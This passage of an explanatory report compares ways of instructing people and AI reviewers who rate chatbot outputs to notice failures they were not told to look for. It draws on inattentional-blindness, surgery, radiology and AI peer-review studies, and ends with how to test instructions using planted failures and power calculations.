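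| Closing question | "Did you notice anything else wrong?" | Under a minute | Faults the rater never saw or has forgotten |
| Named list | "Check for rudeness, unsafe advice and leaked personal data" | Time for each item, and false alarms about listed faults | Faults not on the list |
| Open reading first | "Note anything wrong. The criteria are on the next page" | One more reading | Faults that look ordinary |
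| Separate passes | "Read once for rudeness, then again for safety" | One reading per pass | Faults that belong to no pass |
| Different targets | One rater checks for rudeness, another for unsafe advice | More raters, or fewer for each fault | Faults on nobody's list |
| Specific follow-up question | "This answer gives a dose. Is it safe?" | A question to write, and complaints about things that are fine | Faults nobody asks about |
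| AI highlights or AI second reader | A program marks doubtful sentences or writes its own review | Computing costs, and time to sort out false alarms | Faults the program can't recognise or lacks the source to check |

No known experiment has compared these designs on people who rate AI outputs. The evidence comes from psychology, surgery and radiotherapy, and from tests in which AI models review scientific papers. The AI tests can't show what people would notice, but some varied the instructions while keeping the errors the same.

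### Warnings and closing questions

A warning should help if people who know they can miss obvious things watch out for them. Daniel Simons, who made the basketball film with Chabris, tested this in *Monkeying around with the gorillas in our midst* (2010). By then the film was so famous that many people expected a gorilla when asked to count passes. Simons made a new version in which a gorilla appeared, but a curtain also changed colour and one player left the game.

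*Expecting the unexpected does not improve one's chances of seeing it*, from the University of Illinois, reports that everyone who knew the original film spotted the gorilla, as did about half of those who had never heard of it. But only 17% of those who knew the film noticed the curtain change or the departing player, compared with 29% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is poor evidence that a warning does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. Simons also showed the new film to an audience of mostly vision scientists who knew the old one, and most missed at least one of the two changes.

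These viewers knew about the film, but they had not been told to report anything odd and still had to count passes. Even so, the result suggests that a warning with a vivid example works like a one-item list. If a team tells its raters about the dangerous painkiller dose, they will probably check doses.

A closing question gives people a second chance and somewhere to report what they saw. Most of the students with hypotheses still missed the gorilla in the dataset, even though they had a closing question. In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, which Hults and colleagues review, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model cadaver, where a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve were also in view. Only four said yes when asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual. When the questions became more specific, 13 said they had noticed the screw or the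 nerve.

In a follow-up with 50 people, 11 reported something unusual when asked an open question at the end, and 23 said they had seen the screw when asked about it directly. An open question therefore seems to elicit perhaps a third to a half of the sightings people would report if asked directly, though some of those reports may be false alarms.

A direct question can't help people report something they never noticed. In a study by Hults and colleagues, 142 people watched a video of a simulated cardiac arrest and then went through a list of events, ticking those they had seen. The list included the failure of the oxygen supply, but 76% did not tick it. The participants had to answer from memory, however, whereas a rater can reread the text. "Reread the answer and report anything else that could harm the user" may therefore work better than "did you notice anything else?", though it requires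 another reading.

### Lists and specific questions

People with a list know what to look for before they start, which is why the radiologists who had a breast mass on theirs almost never missed it. A list also helped people who check the output of software. *Development and validation of a checklist* reports that eight physicists reviewing automatically generated radiotherapy plans missed 13 of 40 planted errors (32.5%) without a checklist and 5 of 40 (12.5%) with one. All eight worked without the checklist first, so practice may explain part of the gain. When 14 physics residents were split into separate groups, those without a revised checklist missed 47.5% of the errors and those with it missed 30%, but with so few residents the difference could be due to chance.

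These totals can't show whether a checklist makes people overlook faults outside it, but a test of AI reviewers gives some idea of the trade-off. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning. Some errors were in citations, numbers or mathematics, and others were more general, ranging from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the rest of the paper.

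Three AI models reviewed every paper under each of three instructions. The shortest was a single sentence asking for a referee's report. The second, at 471 words, named four kinds of error to look for and gave a short example of each. The longest, at nearly 6,000 words, also explained in detail how to look for them. The table gives averages for the three models, and the range for false alarms, which come from copies of the papers with no planted errors.

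| Papers | Instruction | All planted errors found | General errors found | Share of complaints that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | One sentence | 36% | 47% | 1 to 9% |
| Astrophysics | Short list | 47% | 41% | 17 to 27% |
| Astrophysics | Detailed instructions | 51% | 55% | 3 to 6% |
| Machine learning | One sentence | 40% | 55% | 4 to 9% |
| Machine learning | Short list | 64% | 58% | 11 to 21% |
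| Machine learning | Detailed instructions | 68% | 70% | 12 to 23% |

The short list brought most of the gain in errors found, but for most of the models it at least doubled the share of false complaints, many of which were about mathematics. In the astrophysics papers, the models found fewer general errors with the list than without it. The list covered contradictions but, judging by its headings, not typos. The 6-point drop may be a small effect of narrowing what the models looked for, or it may be chance, since it did not recur in the machine-learning papers.

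Detailed instructions changed what an AI agent did as well as what it reported. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, on astrophysics papers. Given a one-sentence instruction, it read each paper and wrote a reply. Given the detailed instructions, it also wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations. The share of errors it found rose from 29% to 61%, and its time per paper rose from 1.4 to 8.7 minutes. The students who never plotted their data might also have benefited from an instruction that names a step to carry out. But few raters would read 6,000 words of guidance, and some developers in the security experiment ignored a far shorter checklist.

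A team with no room for a list can add one sentence instead, and two further tests suggest that it should specify which things to compare. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and had two older AI models review them. Adding a sentence that asked the models to check particular things against each other, such as the numbers in the abstract against those in the results and tables, raised the share of errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%.

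A vaguer request made little difference in the other test. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 31 papers in which human reviewers had found a figure that contradicted the text. Six AI models identified the contradiction in 4.3% of their reviews under a neutral instruction and in 7.0% when told to check for contradictions, a difference that could be chance. When the instruction named the figure, without saying anything was wrong with it, the share rose to 20.4%. The true rates are probably lower, because the AI graders were lenient. Two people checked 19 reviews from an earlier batch that the graders had accepted, and only 10 were confirmed by both.

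The two tests used different models and errors, so the wording may not fully explain the different results. But code reviewers also did badly with a general request and much better once someone mentioned security. Telling reviewers to be careful without telling them where to look seems to help little.

Specific questions can also prompt misplaced concerns. When Zhang and colleagues named the figure, the share of reviews that raised a concern about it rose from 20% to 82%, but most of those concerns missed the real contradiction. A rater who has to answer "Is this dose safe?" for every dose may likewise start objecting to safe doses.

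Someone also has to decide what to ask about. Zhang and colleagues had the models choose, by ranking the figures most central to each paper and checking the top three. This doubled the computing and found 4.8% of the contradictions, about the same as with no help. Only a third of the shortlists contained the flawed figure, since important figures are not especially likely to be wrong. For raters, a team could instead tie the questions to the content, so that an answer that mentions a dose prompts a question about the dose. That would have caught the painkiller answer, but only if someone had thought of doses beforehand.

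### Open readings, separate passes and different targets

An open reading lets people read the text before they know the criteria for judging it. The best evidence for it comes from another surgical experiment in the review by Hults and colleagues. Seventy-three surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation with a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. A randomly chosen group had to count the movements of two instruments, and the others just watched. Thirty-six of the 39 who counted (92%) missed the swab, compared with 18 of the 34 who only watched (53%). The difference is 39 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 56, calculated by the method used for the breast tumour. About nine in ten people in each group saw the suture.

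People were much more likely to notice the object at the edge when they had no counting task, although half of them still missed it. Nobody in the experiment watched freely first and counted afterwards. A rater who does the same job all day knows the criteria after the first answer, so an open reading may soon turn into a search for rudeness. It would be safer to give the open reading to people who have never seen the criteria.

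An open reading could also strengthen raters' general impression, which Hosking and colleagues suspected influences their other scores. Locking the open comments before the form shows the criteria would not remove that impression.

Separate passes are meant to spare people from looking for several things at once, but the evidence that they help is thin. Zubeldia and colleagues built an AI reviewer called Skepthical, which divides the work among specialist programs for citations, mathematics and numbers, and another for general problems. It found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers, compared with 61% for Claude Code with the same instructions. On machine-learning papers, the two performed about equally. Skepthical took about 24 minutes per paper, compared with nine for Claude Code, and used models from three companies, so the separate passes may have contributed nothing to its lead.

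Skepthical's reports show why at least one review pass should not be limited to a particular type of error. Skepthical found 31 of the mathematical errors, but its mathematics specialist identified only seven of them, and most of the rest came from the general reading of the whole paper. The numbers specialist did better, identifying 27 of 36 numerical errors. The citation and numbers specialists missed errors mainly because they never selected the faulty statements for checking.

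When reviewers are given different targets, one can be assigned to look for failures that another was not. Hults and colleagues suggest an extra review by people with other goals for this reason, and the software inspectors with fault-specific scenarios did well as teams. Dividing the targets need not take more working hours than having several people look for the same thing, but it gives up some protection against ordinary lapses. If each reviewer catches 70% of the faults they look for, and they miss faults independently, three reviewers with the same target catch 97% between them (1 − 0.3³). With three separate targets, only one person looks for each kind of fault, and 30% get through unless another reviewer happens to notice them.

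### AI highlights

Highlights steer people towards doubtful passages, but they may also steer them away from everything else. The most alarming evidence comes from the study of surgeons that used the screw and the displaced nerve. Some of the surgeons saw outlines of hidden structures, such as arteries and optic nerves, drawn over the camera image. Only one of these 15 noticed an unexpected object, compared with 12 of the 17 who had an ordinary display. The miss rates were 93% and 29%, a difference of 64 percentage points (confidence interval 31 to 81). The outlines did help the surgeons steer more accurately. But none of the 15 noticed the displaced optic nerve, a serious complication, even though optic nerves were among the structures outlined.

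Other surgical studies cast doubt on whether drawing guidance over the view causes people to miss things. In one, medical students and junior doctors searched a model head for a bulging artery. Nine of the ten who had no guidance noticed a stray surgical clip, compared with only two to four out of ten in each of the four groups with guidance. One of those four groups had its guidance on a separate screen, with nothing drawn over the view.

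Overlays made no clear difference in the swab experiment. Seven of 24 people noticed the swab without an overlay, seven of 24 with a wire outline and five of 25 with a solid one. The counting task reduced detection far more than the overlays did. The researchers point out that these people only watched a video, whereas the surgeons in the earlier studies had to keep the tracking equipment lined up while they worked.

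If that explanation is right, highlights are risky for raters because of the work they create. A rater who has to accept or reject twelve marked sentences has a demanding new task, and may consider the review finished after the twelfth. A few marks that need no response should do less harm. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, flags did not seem to make clinicians miss more of the unflagged omissions, though only three clinicians took part. Teams could also hide the highlights until the rater has finished reading, so that the first reading is independent.

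### AI second readers

An AI second reader writes its own review, and a person then sorts through its findings. This avoids some of the problem with highlights, but how well it works depends heavily on the model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence instruction, and they found 12%, 37% and 60% of the errors in astrophysics papers. Newer models have since replaced all three. The best results, with detailed instructions or specialist programs, were 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. A panel of AI models decided which errors counted as found, and a person who checked its decisions on one paper agreed with 127 of the 132 decisions.

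Some kinds of complaint need more sorting than others. About 3% of the AI reviewers' complaints about general matters were false, compared with 30% of their complaints about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A team might reasonably read all the general complaints and have a program or a specialist check the mathematical ones.

The second reader also needs to see whatever the output was supposed to follow. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a chatbot that was asked to use three web passages to say what it costs to add a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages did not contain enough information to answer. An AI judge that saw only this reply passed it three times out of three. When the same judge also saw the passages, it objected because one of them gave a price per square foot.

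Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how much access to the source helps judges, using a public set of claims with known errors. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Long sources need not be an obstacle, since in another of their tests a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it had found with all of it.

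An AI reader may be able to tell without a source whether a dose of a common painkiller is safe, but it needs the transcript to check whether a patient mentioned an allergy. A narrow instruction can also limit what it notices, as happened with Shin's models when they were told to concentrate on a lung nodule. If a team gives its AI reader the rudeness guidelines, the AI will mainly repeat the human reviewers' check for rudeness.

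Reviewers should know what the AI can't check. *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* describes a checklist for people who read bone and joint images with AI help. It prompts them to search the whole image and to consider what the AI cannot assess. Raters could have a similar note, such as "the program was not given the patient's record".

### What a second reviewer adds

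Suppose that a team reviews 1,000 outputs, ten of which contain a flagrant unassigned failure. If one reviewer misses 66% of such failures, about 6.6 of the ten will pass. A second reviewer with the same miss rate who misses failures independently would leave

10 × 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 4.4

Two people with the same instructions are unlikely to be independent. Both will tend to catch a failure that lies close to what they are looking for and to miss one that lies far from it, like the tumour outside the chest wall. Let m be the miss rate and r the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same failures. Then

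share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations between AI reviewers of about 0.2 to 0.54. The highest was between a hosted reviewing service and models given only the one-sentence instruction. Skepthical and Claude Code shared their instructions but had a correlation of only 0.27, perhaps because they used different models and carried out the work differently.

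| Second reviewer | Failures that pass, out of ten |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 |
| Same miss rate, independent misses | 4.4 |
| Same miss rate, correlation of 0.27 | 5.0 |
| Same miss rate, correlation of 0.54 | 5.6 |
| Misses exactly the same failures | 6.6 |
| Has the failure on a list and misses 3% | 0.2 |

The miss rates of 66% without a list and 3% with one come from radiology, and both are for a single breast tumour. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for raters. The correlations come from AI systems. The last row also assumes that the second reviewer's list names the right failure.

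Even so, the example shows why a second reviewer's instructions matter more than their presence. If the two reviewers are independent, the second reads 1,000 outputs to catch 2.2 more failures, or one for every 450 outputs. With a correlation of 0.54, the second reviewer catches about one for every 970. If the second reviewer also wrongly objected to 3% of the 990 sound outputs, someone would have to look through about 30 false alarms to find the one or two new failures.

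### Testing an instruction with planted failures

A team can measure its own rates instead of borrowing them by planting failures and assigning instructions at random. Each rater might receive 50 real chatbot answers, including the polite one with the dangerous dose. The team could tell some raters to flag rude answers and others to flag anything wrong, including rudeness. If there are enough raters, it could tell a third group that it is mostly worried about rudeness but wants to know about any problem. Everything else should be the same for every group, including the answers and their order, the time limit, the pay and the form. If only the broad group had a comment box, any difference in what the groups flagged could be due to the box.

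Raters must be able to see and recognise the planted failure. Before the test, the team should show the answer to other people from the same pool and ask them to look for unsafe advice, because designers can misjudge how noticeable an error is. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their planted errors from subtle to blatant, but the AI reviewers found the "subtle" typos more often than the "clear" contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. Alharbi left the correct figures or statements elsewhere in each paper so that reviewers could check the errors against them. The team should also prepare several failures, such as a wrong dose, a leaked address and an invented court case, and give each rater one of them, because a result from a single planted sentence may not apply to others.

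Only the first planted failure a rater encounters is truly unexpected, so planting ten in a batch does not give ten results per rater. Putting two failures in the same answer also raises the chance that the rater notices at least one. If a rater would notice each one half the time, and independently, that chance is 75%. Hults and colleagues therefore recommend using a single unexpected object, or at least counting the first separately. If a team does plant several failures, it should count only the first one each rater encounters, whether or not the rater reports it.

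Participants should see nothing beforehand that reveals the purpose of the test. In one of the studies that Hults and colleagues criticise, chiropractic students received a questionnaire before they looked at X-rays with gorillas in them, and the last question was whether they knew of an earlier study about a gorilla in a scan. A consent form that mentions "unexpected errors" would also reveal the purpose.

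The main result should be the share of raters who report the failure on the form unprompted, since those reports are what would reach the developer. Afterwards, the team can ask whether anything else seemed wrong, then whether any answer gave unsafe medical advice. It should also ask about a failure that was not there, as Boger and colleagues did with an absent gorilla, to see how readily people say yes. These answers help separate raters who never saw the dose from those who saw it but did not report it. The team should decide in advance which answer counts as noticing, because Hults and colleagues found that many studies left this unclear. It also needs to count false alarms on the other 49 answers, and whoever judges them should not know which instruction the rater received.

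The number of raters depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. Let p₁ and p₂ be the expected miss rates in two equal groups and p̄ their average. Then

raters per group = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell a miss rate of 66% from one of 30%, p̄ is 0.48 and the calculation is

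[1.96 × 0.707 + 0.84 × 0.659]² ÷ 0.36² ≈ 3.76 ÷ 0.130 ≈ 29

or about 30 raters per group. To tell 40% from 20%, it is

[1.96 × 0.648 + 0.84 × 0.632]² ÷ 0.20² ≈ 3.25 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 81

or about 80 per group. The formula is an approximation, and a team that plans to use Fisher's exact test, which is stricter in small samples, should recruit about 35 and 90 instead.

Smaller effects take many more raters to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 30% takes about 356 raters per group. The code-review experiment by Spadini and colleagues had 85 developers, so it could not settle whether a 9-point loss was real. A company that employs thousands of raters could reach the necessary numbers by planting one failure in each rater's ordinary work. This would also make the test more realistic, since people may read more carefully in an experiment than they normally do. The company would have to remove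 the planted answers before using the ratings to train a model. It would also need to keep the failures rare, because raters who hear from colleagues that some answers are traps will start to look for them.
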